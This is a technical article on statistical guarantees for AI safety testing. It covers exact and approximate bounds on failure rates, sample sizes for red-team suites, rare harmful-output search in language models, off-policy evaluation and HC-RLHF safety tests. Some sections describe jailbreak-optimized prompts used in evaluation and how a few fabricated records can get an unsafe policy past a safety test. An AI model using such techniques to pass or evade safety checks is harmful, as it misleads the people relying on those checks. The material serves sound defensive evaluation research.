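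The same problem appears on a real benchmark, a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain in which models spell out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. When Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for published results, some had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 1. With 20 questions, the interval has zero width if a model gets everything right or everything wrong, and it extends below 0 or above 1 if there are only one, two or three failures (or successes). If the 20 questions were attempts to elicit harmful outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate would be zero for a model that resisted them all.

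### The exact bound for a clean result

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a valid alternative in 1934. Suppose a system fails each of n independent trials with probability p. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. If a rate is so high that a clean result would have a probability below δ, the method excludes it. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the upper bound is

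U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With k failures, U is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses this one-sided bound to decide how many answers a language model must generate before at least one is likely to be acceptable.

Coverage follows almost directly from the definition. For a true rate p, U is too low only if the number of failures is so small that the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. Let k* be the largest such number. The bound is too low exactly when k* or fewer failures occur, and the probability of that is below δ. (If no such number exists, the bound is never too low.)

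With no failures in 20 trials and δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, the Hoeffding bound is 0.274, and the t bound is 0. When every score is 0 or 1, the exact bound equals Gaffke's bound, in which the imaginary worst output is one imaginary failure. As with Gaffke's bound on clean samples, no valid bound can be lower here unless it adds its own randomness.

Standard software often returns two-sided intervals, which split the chance of error equally between the lower and upper ends. For 0 failures in 20, the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent exact interval is 0.168. A tester who needs only a 95 percent upper bound can use the upper end of a two-sided 90 percent interval, which is 0.139.

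### Three thousand trials or one and a half million

To show that a failure rate is at most p₀, a tester who sees no failures needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p₀)),

or roughly 3/p₀ at δ = 0.05, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 the exact number is 2,995. Hoeffding's bound requires ln(1/δ)/(2p₀²), or about 1.5 million clean trials.

The factor of 500 comes from the variance. A score that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but Hoeffding's bound allows for a variance of 1/4. Its limit on the probability of a clean result is therefore e^(−2np²), while the true probability is about e^(−np). When p is small, p² is much smaller, so Hoeffding's bound needs a much larger n to reach the same confidence. Maurer and Pontil's bound avoids most of this increase by estimating the variance, and needs about 8,600 clean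 trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, examined eight public evaluation suites with 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent when a system passes every item. None has enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A system with that failure rate would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59.4 percent of the time, and all 2,100 items of the largest suite 12.2 percent of the time. Kaur recommends that developers report the exact bound on the failure rate instead of just the absence of failures. For 520 prompts with no failures, the bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174.

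A safe system can also fail a test this strict. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials to about 4,740, and a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 then has a 31 percent chance of passing.

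The tester has to choose that allowance before starting. Suppose a developer runs 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,742, hoping to see no more. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass at one stage or the other with probability 7.6 percent, rather than the intended 5 percent. The confidence sequences mentioned earlier are one remedy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to build one for pass-or-fail checks with adaptive stopping. It remains valid under early stopping, but its bounds are looser than they need to be when failures are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores the low variance.

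### Wilson, Bayesian and exact intervals

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's score interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior to the usual interval. They also don't recommend Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, still uses a normal approximation, but it takes the variance at the candidate rate θ instead of the observed share. Its ends are the two solutions of

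(p̂ − θ)² = z²·θ(1 − θ)/n,

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution. With no failures, p̂ is zero and the upper solution is z²/(n + z²), so the interval does not shrink to a point. For a one-sided bound at δ = 0.05, z is 1.645, which gives 0.119 for 20 clean trials.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and updates it with the data. A uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its 95 percent quantile is the upper bound. With no failures, this bound is 1 − δ^(1/(n + 1)), or 0.133 for 20 trials. The exact upper bound is the same quantile of beta(k + 1, n − k), so the uniform prior gives the same bound as the exact method would with one more passed trial.

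| Upper bound, δ = 0.05 | 0 failures in 20 | 8 failures in 400 | Clean trials to show at most 1 in 1,000 | Valid at every rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0 | 0.032 | 2 | No |
| Wilson | 0.119 | 0.035 | 2,703 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.133 | 0.036 | 2,994 | No |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.139 | 0.036 | 2,995 | Yes |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.453 | 0.061 | 8,609 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.274 | 0.081 | about 1.5 million | Yes |

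The argument for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals is that a 95 percent interval should have about 95 percent coverage. Because the number of failures is a whole number, an exact method cannot have exactly 95 percent coverage at every failure rate, so it has to exceed 95 percent at most rates to avoid falling below it at any. This makes its intervals wider, so a test needs more questions to reach the same precision. In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage even at small N. Good average coverage may be enough for someone who evaluates many models with widely varying accuracy.

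However, the simulations were almost bound to favor the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. The interval is constructed to contain 95 percent of the updated probability for every dataset, so if the true rates come from the prior, average coverage must be 95 percent at every sample size. The researchers also tried distributions in which models mostly do well or mostly do badly, while keeping the uniform prior. Bayesian coverage then generally did not fall below that of the usual interval, though the usual interval has poor coverage near 0 and 1.

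A safety claim usually concerns one system whose unknown failure rate is near zero, and an interval with good average coverage can still have poor coverage at such rates. At N = 100 and a true failure rate of 0.00176, the two-sided 95 percent Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84 percent of the time, because a single failure pushes its lower end above that rate. This error overstates the failure rate, so it would not let an unsafe system pass, but it barely changes the average coverage over uniformly distributed rates.

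One-sided Wilson bounds can also make a system look safer than it is. With 20 trials, the Wilson bound is too low in 7.9 percent of tests when the true failure rate is just above 0.119, and the Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is too low in 5.8 percent of tests when the rate is just above 0.133.

The choice of prior can matter much more than this. Jeffreys' prior, beta(½, ½), is another common choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge. It gives an upper bound of about 0.09 after 20 clean trials, and if the true failure rate is just above that, the bound will be too low in about 15 percent of tests. A developer might instead choose beta(1, 99) because earlier systems failed about 1 percent of the time. Twenty clean trials would then give a bound of 0.025, and if the new system's true rate were 3 percent, the bound would be too low in 54 percent of tests. A Bayesian can reply that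 the prior reflects real information and that coverage at one fixed rate is the wrong standard, but the strength of that reply depends on the evidence that the new system resembles the old ones.

For a one-sided safety claim with few failures, the exact bound is the better choice because its guarantee holds at every failure rate and requires few extra trials. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes one more clean trial than the uniform-prior method and about 11 percent more clean trials than Wilson's. The objection to exact intervals is stronger when estimating a model's accuracy in the middle of the range. Bayesian methods also extend more easily to complicated data, such as grouped questions.

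### The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound

Some tests that look pass-or-fail use graded scores, such as a classifier's probability that an output is unsafe. The binomial distribution then doesn't apply directly, so the exact bound loses its guarantee. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound works for independent scores between 0 and 1 drawn from the same distribution, and it stays tight when their average is near zero.

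It combines two limits on the probability that a sample mean is as low as the observed value a when the true mean is b. The first comes from Hoeffding's 1963 paper and keeps the dependence on b that his better-known formula gives up:

P(X̄ ≤ a) ≤ e^(−n·h(a, b)), where h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If every score is zero, the right-hand side reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ, the exact probability of no failures in a pass-or-fail test. The second limit, from Vidmantas Bentkus in 2004, is e ≈ 2.718 times the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and rate b is at most na rounded up to a whole number. For each limit, the tester finds the value of b that makes it equal δ, and reports the smaller value. Both limits apply to the same probability, so the tester doesn't need to divide δ between them.

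With 20 scores of zero, the result is 0.139, the same as the exact bound. With 8 failures in 400 trials, the first limit is 0.042, the second is 0.040, the exact bound is 0.036, and the simple Hoeffding bound is 0.081. On pass-or-fail data, the exact bound is never worse. On graded scores, Gaffke's bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding–Bentkus. For the earlier clean sample of 100 scores of 0.02, Gaffke's bound is 0.049 and Hoeffding–Bentkus gives 0.074.

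In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) computed Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds for a system that checks a language model's output claim by claim as the model writes, and regenerates any claim that a separate guardrail model flags. The harm score is the guardrail's probability that the final output is unsafe. They tested two Llama 3.1 models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, and attached text to the requests that was optimized to break the models' safeguards. The average harm score on test prompts stayed below the bound in each setting.

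This agreement is reassuring but does not measure coverage, because a loose bound would also lie above the test averages. Estimating coverage would require many repetitions with new calibration samples. The theorem's notation suggests a guarantee for each prompt, but the proof bounds only an average over prompts.

Kang and colleagues also certify several configurations of the system at once by dividing δ among them. The number of trials needed per configuration rises only moderately, because the sample-size formula uses the logarithm of δ. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally among 20 configurations gives each a δ of 0.0025. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,989 failure-free trials per configuration instead of 2,995.

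### Finding harmful outputs that sampling misses

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate but no evidence that the rate is above zero. For very rare outputs, more sampling soon becomes impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. To get an upper bound of 10⁻⁹, the exact method would need about three billion trials with no failures.

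In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. This bound holds with certainty because they compute it from the model's token probabilities, not from a random sample.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. All possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of any path through it is the product of its token probabilities. The method assumes that a response which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the entire probability of a harmful partial response counts towards the total probability of a harmful response. The sum over the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on that total, since other harmful branches may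 remain undiscovered.

The tree is much too large to search completely, so the method looks first where harm seems likely:

1. It collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses and computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets.
2. It ranks unfinished responses by how closely their activations match this difference and by how probable they are.
3. It extends the highest-ranked response with its most probable next tokens and checks each extension for harm.
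4. It adds the probability of each harmful extension to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch.

It uses half of its budget this way and the rest to complete promising responses with the most probable tokens. A poor ranking makes the lower bound less useful but never invalid.

In the experiments, each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in any of the reported comparisons. For a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B how to rob a bank, the search found that the probability of a harmful response was at least 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ at some settings. That disproves a claim that the rate for this prompt is below one in a million. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 750,000 attempts on average to produce the first harmful response. For a prompt about explosives, the lower bounds for Microsoft's Phi-4 ranged from 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, too low to matter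 much in practice for a single prompt.

The search does not lower the upper bound. For the bank-robbery prompt, the upper end of the exact two-sided interval was between 0.086 and 0.119, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only a few dozen responses. The true probability could lie anywhere in a range spanning about five orders of magnitude. In principle, the same tree could also give a guaranteed upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of all complete responses known to be harmless. But to show a rate below one in a million, the search would have to cover more than 99.9999 percent of the probability, which a model typically spreads over an enormous number of responses.

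Another limit is how the experiments defined harm. Three of the four classified a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, a response counted as harmful if it named a general networking package, even after a warning that such intrusion is illegal. The lower bound is certain for the probability that a response contains a listed word, but such a response does not always involve the harm that matters. The search also needs access to the model's internals, and Nazeri and colleagues tried it only on small open models and individual prompts. Most safety claims concern distributions of prompts, which they leave to future work.

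Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweight the results to represent the original. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that the estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. They therefore cannot replace the exact bound when the claim is that the failure rate is below some limit.

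## Judging a new policy from another policy's records

A tester can usually get outputs from a chatbot by running it, but trying a new insulin-dosing rule on patients could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. If the tester has records of decisions made under an older rule, off-policy evaluation can use them to estimate how the new rule would perform. In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. A trajectory is one complete run, including its situations, actions and resulting score.

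### Importance weights

Let π_b be the policy that produced the records and π_e the new policy. Suppose a trajectory τ contains the actions a₁, …, a_T, taken in situations s₁, …, s_T. Its importance weight is the product of T ratios:

w(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)].

This equals the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The chance that a patient responds to a dose in a certain way appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the tester needs to know only the action probabilities. If c(τ) is the trajectory's harm score, between 0 and 1, the weighted score has the right average:

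E_b[w(τ)·c(τ)] = Σ P_b(τ)·[P_e(τ)/P_b(τ)]·c(τ)
= Σ P_e(τ)·c(τ) = E_e[c(τ)].

The second line requires the old policy to take, at least occasionally, every action the new policy might take. Otherwise some of the new policy's trajectories are missing from the sum.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, combined these weights with confidence bounds so a developer could get a guarantee on a new policy before running it.

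### A range of ten billion

Weighting preserves the average but can widen the range of the scores. Suppose each trajectory has ten steps, and at every step the new policy takes one particular action, which the old policy chooses with probability just above 0.1. The ratio is just below 10 at each step where the old policy takes that action, so a trajectory that has the action at all ten steps gets a weight close to 10¹⁰. Harm scores between 0 and 1 therefore become weighted scores between 0 and nearly 10¹⁰.

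Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range. To get a margin of 0.01 at δ = 0.05, the tester needs

n = (10¹⁰)²·ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴

trajectories. Without weighting, about 15,000 would be enough.

### Why large samples do not rescue the t bound

The t bound doesn't use the range, but it has to estimate the spread from the sample. In the ten-step example, only about one in 10,000 tests of a million trajectories would contain a full match. In all other tests, every weighted score is zero, so the t bound is zero too, even if the new policy always causes the worst harm.

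The number of trajectories needed depends on how far apart the policies are. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate needs roughly e^D trajectories, up to a factor that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. Here D is the average logarithm of the weight over the new policy's trajectories, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the ten-step example, e^D is 10¹⁰. Because D adds up over the steps, the required sample tends to grow exponentially with trajectory length.

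The t bound can also fail when the two policies look fairly similar. Suppose each trajectory has 100 steps with two possible actions, and the old policy picks each action half the time while the new one picks the first action 70 percent of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same pair of distributions, as binomials. Suppose also that every trajectory scores 1, so the target mean is 1 and the weighted scores are simply the weights. Trajectories with 70 or more first actions make up 55 percent of the new policy's runs but only about 4 in 100,000 of the old policy's. About two-thirds of samples of 10,000 old-policy runs contain none of them. In those samples the weighted scores average about 0.45 with a standard error near 0.15, so the t bound is about 0.7, below the target mean of 1.

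That standard error looks small only because the large weights are missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran this example with up to a million draws and found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error. The skewness γ of the weights is about 23 million, so by the earlier rule that n should exceed about 120·γ², the t bound would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ trajectories to come close to its stated coverage.

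They suggest a different check, the expected share of the largest weight in the sum of all weights. A share above about 0.01 is a warning that a few trajectories dominate the estimate. A low share is less conclusive. In one of their examples, a rare, enormous weight is missing from most samples, so the share looks low.

### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues dealt with the range by capping the weighted scores. They were bounding a reward from below, and for that purpose a cap is harmless. Replacing every value above a cap h with h can only lower the average, so a number that lies below the capped average also lies below the true one. If Y is the capped score, with sample mean Ȳ and sample standard deviation s, their lower bound is

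L = Ȳ − s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7h·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

This is Maurer and Pontil's bound with the cap h in place of the range. A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap lowers the average too much. The tester has to choose h without looking at the scores used in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to compute L.

Capping the weights also makes an upper bound on harm unreliable. Suppose each record contains one decision. The old policy takes a risky action once in 1,000 decisions, and the new policy takes it once in ten. The risky action always scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the new policy's true average harm is 0.1. Each record of the risky action has weight 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, but suppose a cap reduces it to 10. The weighted harm then averages 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so with enough data the upper bound settles near 0.01,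 a tenth of the true average.

The solution is to weight the absence of harm. Since harm scores lie between 0 and 1,

E_e[c] = 1 − E_e[1 − c] = 1 − E_b[w·(1 − c)].

If L is a valid lower bound on the average of w·(1 − c), then U = 1 − L is a valid upper bound on the target mean. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues call this mirroring in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) and trace its use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues.

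In the example, a harmless record has weight 0.9/0.999 = 0.9009, and a risky one contributes zero. A sample of 1,000 records has a 36.8 percent chance of containing no risky action. In such samples, the t bound on the weighted harm is 0. The mirrored t bound is 0.0991, which is only slightly too low because the weights of the harmless records reflect that the new policy takes those actions less often. The capped bound, with h = 1, is 0.108 and covers the target mean.

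Mirroring also gives a safe answer when the old policy never took some action that the new one may take. Trajectories containing that action are missing from the records, so they add nothing to the average of w·(1 − c), which has the same effect as giving them all the worst harm score. They would count as harmless in the average of w·c.

Mirroring doesn't make the t bound valid in general. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the mirrored t bound is the same as the ordinary t bound, with the 63.4 percent coverage found earlier for one severe output in a hundred. But with mirroring, when rare, large weights are missing from a sample, their absence raises the upper bound on harm instead of lowering it.

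### Mountain cars and advertisements

In their first experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They generated 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps under a mediocre policy and used them to bound the performance of a better one. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

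| Method | 95 percent lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Capped scores | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Performance lies between 0 and 1, so the last two bounds are useless. Anderson's lower bound remains informative because it depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. The best cap was around 100.

The second experiment used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the capped bound reached 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it reached 0.0803, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. With two bounds, though, the chance that at least one is wrong can be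 as high as 10 percent.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, then used such bounds to choose policies. Their algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on its performance is at least the old policy's performance. They compared the capped bound with two approximate ones, the t bound and a bootstrap bound that used 2,000 resamples of the weighted returns and corrected for bias and skew.

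A test on artificial data with a known mean compared 95 percent lower bounds computed from 20 to 2,000 draws, with 100,000 trials. The capped bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound exceeded it in fewer than the allowed 5 percent of trials when samples were small, and in close to 5 percent when they were larger. The bootstrap bound exceeded it in about 5 percent of trials at all sample sizes.

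This check is weak evidence for the approximate methods because its draws came from a gamma distribution with a skewness of only 1.4. Fewer than one value in 20 million from that distribution exceeds ten times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was over 1,600 times the mean. The check also covers only lower bounds, where a long upper tail makes the t bound conservative. For 20 of these draws, the earlier approximation gives an error rate of about 1.5 percent for a t lower bound but 8.5 percent for a t upper bound.

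The three methods differed most in how much data they needed. On mountain car, the capped bound could support an improvement from a single batch of 900 trajectories, or 400 when the search guarded against overfitting. The t bound needed fewer, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, collecting new data with each adopted policy, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000 trajectories in one batch, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

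Wrongly accepted policies were rare. Thomas and colleagues found none in the advertising problem or in a gridworld, where an agent crosses a four-by-four board, and fewer than 0.6 percent on mountain car with any method. But the advertising results come from ten trials, and the exact bound for pass-or-fail results shows that finding no errors in ten trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26 percent.

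The experiments also used a version of the algorithm that reuses old test data in later rounds. After the first change of policy, those data have influenced which policies the algorithm proposes, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Thomas and colleagues considered this effect small compared with how conservative the capped bound is. Even with fresh test data, the risk adds up over rounds. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, which reaches 1 after twenty rounds at δ = 0.05 and so no longer guarantees anything.

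### Bounds that need no cap

Several newer bounds dispense with both the cap and the largest possible weight. One comes from the betting game described earlier, which *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) adapted to weighted data. For a candidate mean harm θ, each record now multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ·[w·(1 − c) − (1 − θ)]/(1 − θ).

When w = 1, this is the earlier game. The gambler can never lose more than the share λ because w·(1 − c) is never negative, so large weights can only make the wins larger. The usual argument therefore works without a known maximum weight.

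Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended this to old policies that change as they learn. They use an example of a clinical trial to explain why the largest weight is a poor basis for a margin. Most patients in the trial get a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group gets it with probability 1/1000. Most weights for treated patients are 5, yet a margin based on the largest weight has to allow for 1,000. Their bounds are confidence sequences, so a developer may keep collecting data until the result is clear. Their method can also subtract a prediction of each reward from the observed reward and add back the prediction's average under the new policy, which narrows the bound over time if the predictions are good.

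If the records are independent, Vlassis and Thomas's proof of Gaffke's bound applies here too, because w·(1 − c) is never negative and the proof requires no ceiling. For the 1,000 records without a risky action, Gaffke's bound is

U = 1 − 0.9009·0.05^(1/1000) = 0.102,

compared with 0.108 from the capped bound.

Other recent work replaces the cap with a smoother adjustment. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) assumes only that the average of (w·R)^(1+ε), where R is the reward, is at most some number ν for an ε between 0 and 1. This allows unbounded rewards and, for ε below 1, infinite variance. A tester who wants a numerical guarantee still has to justify ν from outside the sample, because an estimate from a sample without the largest weights would be too low. *PERRY* (2025) instead offers two methods for building intervals from real and synthetic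 data together.

Even with better bounds, evaluating a new policy can require enormous samples. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two environments, each with three actions and at most two hidden states at each step. The old policy has a small memory but gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. The new policy's performance is 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other, but any method that reliably estimates it to within 1/8 needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with unlimited computing power.

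*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the best achievable variance can grow polynomially with the number of steps, instead of exponentially, when the next situation depends only on the current situation and action and the tester can observe both. Achieving this variance generally requires estimating how often each policy visits each situation, or the rewards that follow, and errors in those estimates add error to the bound.

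### One corrupted record

All these guarantees assume that the old policy produced the records. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) examined what happens if a few records are false. They took 1,500 genuine trajectories and a new policy that was worse than the old one, then added fabricated trajectories until a test based on Hoeffding's bound accepted the new policy. They did this for a small gridworld and for a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets the parameters of an insulin calculator.

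The most damaging fabrication is a trajectory with the largest possible weight and a perfect return. In it, the old policy takes a series of actions that it would rarely take but the new policy would often take.

One version of the test divides each weight by the average weight. Practitioners like this version because it usually gives more accurate estimates, but the shared divisor makes the scores dependent, which violates the conditions of Hoeffding's inequality even on clean data. A single fabricated trajectory defeated it in both problems. If that trajectory's weight is much larger than all the others, the estimate is close to the trajectory's return of 1. The test treats the scores as lying between 0 and 1 and subtracts a margin of only 0.03, so the lower bound is about 0.97. In the gridworld, the old policy had a true performance of 0.797, and the worse policy that passed had 0.728.

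With ordinary weights, the test accepted the worse policy after 49 fabricated trajectories in both problems. The number is the same because the largest weight, M, cancels out. Adding k such trajectories to n genuine ones raises the average by about M·k/(n + k), while Hoeffding's margin is M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))). For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the increase first exceeds the margin at k = 49. The test's resistance to fewer fabricated trajectories is a side effect of its wide margin, which would also make it accept almost no policies on clean data.

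The newer bounds lack even that protection. With 1,500 records, one fabricated record with a weight above about 30,000 is enough to push Gaffke's lower bound on w·(1 − c) past 1, the highest possible true average. In the ten-step example, weights can be hundreds of thousands of times larger than that.

Bad records can occur without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas mention misread doctors' notes, faulty sensors and a wrongly configured insulin pump. Such a pump could produce 49 bad records in a morning. A mistake in the logged probabilities can have the same effect. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.1 and the log gives 0.001, the weight is a hundred times too large.

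Their repair, called Panacea, caps the weights at a level that depends on how many false records the tester expects, k, and how far the tester is willing to let them raise the lower bound, α. For ordinary weights the cap is

α / [√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k)].

With 1,500 records, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is about 148 for one false record and 15 for ten. At α = 0.1, adding up to 150 fabricated trajectories did not get the worse policy accepted in either problem. At α = 5, the repair gave nearly no protection, and 49 or 50 fabricated trajectories were enough to get the worse policy accepted. For the version with divided weights, setting α = 0.01 raised the number of fabricated trajectories needed in the diabetes problem from 1 to 65.

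The cap also reduces genuine large weights, which lowers the bound and makes the test reject more good policies. The protection holds only if k is at least the number of false records. The tester has to estimate that number from outside knowledge, such as the known error rate of the system that processed the data.

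## A held-out safety test for a fine-tuned language model

A language-model developer rarely needs importance weights, because it is usually safe to run the new model and score its outputs. The main risk is overfitting. Fine-tuning adjusts a model thousands of times until it does well on the available prompts, so a low average harm score on those prompts is weak evidence about its behavior on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a training method that ends with a safety test on prompts kept out of training.

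### The Seldonian design

HC-RLHF follows the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2019. The user defines unsafe behavior through a function g, which is above zero for an unsafe model, and chooses a failure probability δ. An algorithm that turns random data D into a model is Seldonian if

P(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the whole procedure of drawing data, training a model and deciding whether to release it. A common design has four steps:

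1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use only the candidate data to train one model, the candidate, by any method.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g from the safety data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

A candidate trained only to be useful would often fail the test, so candidate selection uses the test's bound, computed on the candidate data, to look for a model likely to pass. This prediction tends to be too optimistic because the search favors models that happen to suit those data. UMass compensates by doubling the margin during candidate selection, and calls this a "hack". The doubling affects how often candidates pass, but the guarantee holds with or without it.

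The framework counts "No Solution Found" as safe, so an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the guarantee. The developer still needs a model to use, and Chittepu and colleagues mention going back to the base model. The guarantee doesn't cover the base model, which could be more harmful than the rejected candidate.

### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. HC-RLHF uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness, and fits a scoring model to each. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model C gives each response a harm score, here called a cost, which can be any real number. Its training assumes that people judge response y₁ to prompt x more harmful than y₂ with probability

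1 / (1 + e^(−[C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)])).

A model is safe if its average cost is at most a threshold τ, so g is the average cost minus τ. Training maximizes the average reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, under the constraint

C̄ + K·s ≤ τ.

Here C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs. The inflation factor K is

K = ρ₁·t(1 − δ, B − 1)/√B + ρ₂·t(1 − δ, n − 1)/√n,

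where B is the training batch size, n is the number of safety prompts, and t is the quantile from the t bound. Chittepu and colleagues settled on ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 by experiment. The algorithm enforces the constraint with an adjustable penalty that grows while the left-hand side exceeds τ.

Training uses a much larger safety margin than the test. In the main experiments, δ was 0.1 and n was 4,000. Each of four graphics processors handled 16 prompts at a time, with two responses per prompt, which makes B = 128 if the batch covers all four. K is then 0.50, so the training target is an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold. The margin in the safety test is only 0.02 standard deviations.

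After training, the developer runs the candidate on the safety prompts, scores its responses with the cost model and computes the t bound. The algorithm as printed compares this bound with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only when τ = 0. With τ = −12, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass. Subtracting τ from every cost fixes the error.

### The proof and its conditions

The proof uses the standard argument for a safety test. An unsafe model passes only if the upper bound falls below the true g, and a valid bound does so with probability at most δ. The candidate comes from separate data, so it can be treated as fixed when the bound is applied to the safety data.

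The proof uses the t bound, which assumes that the estimates of g follow a normal distribution. With 4,000 prompts, this assumption matters little unless the costs are very skewed. At δ = 0.1, the approximation used earlier gives a failure rate of about 0.1 + 0.125·γ/√n, where γ is the skewness. Even a skewness of 5 raises the rate only from 10 to 11 percent.

In an appendix, Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires every cost to lie between known limits a and b, but they assume these limits without giving values, and the training formula does not impose any. A developer could clip the costs, for example to the range from −20 to 20, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.68 at n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1. Raising costs below −20 to that limit can only increase the average, so only the cap at 20 weakens the safety claim.

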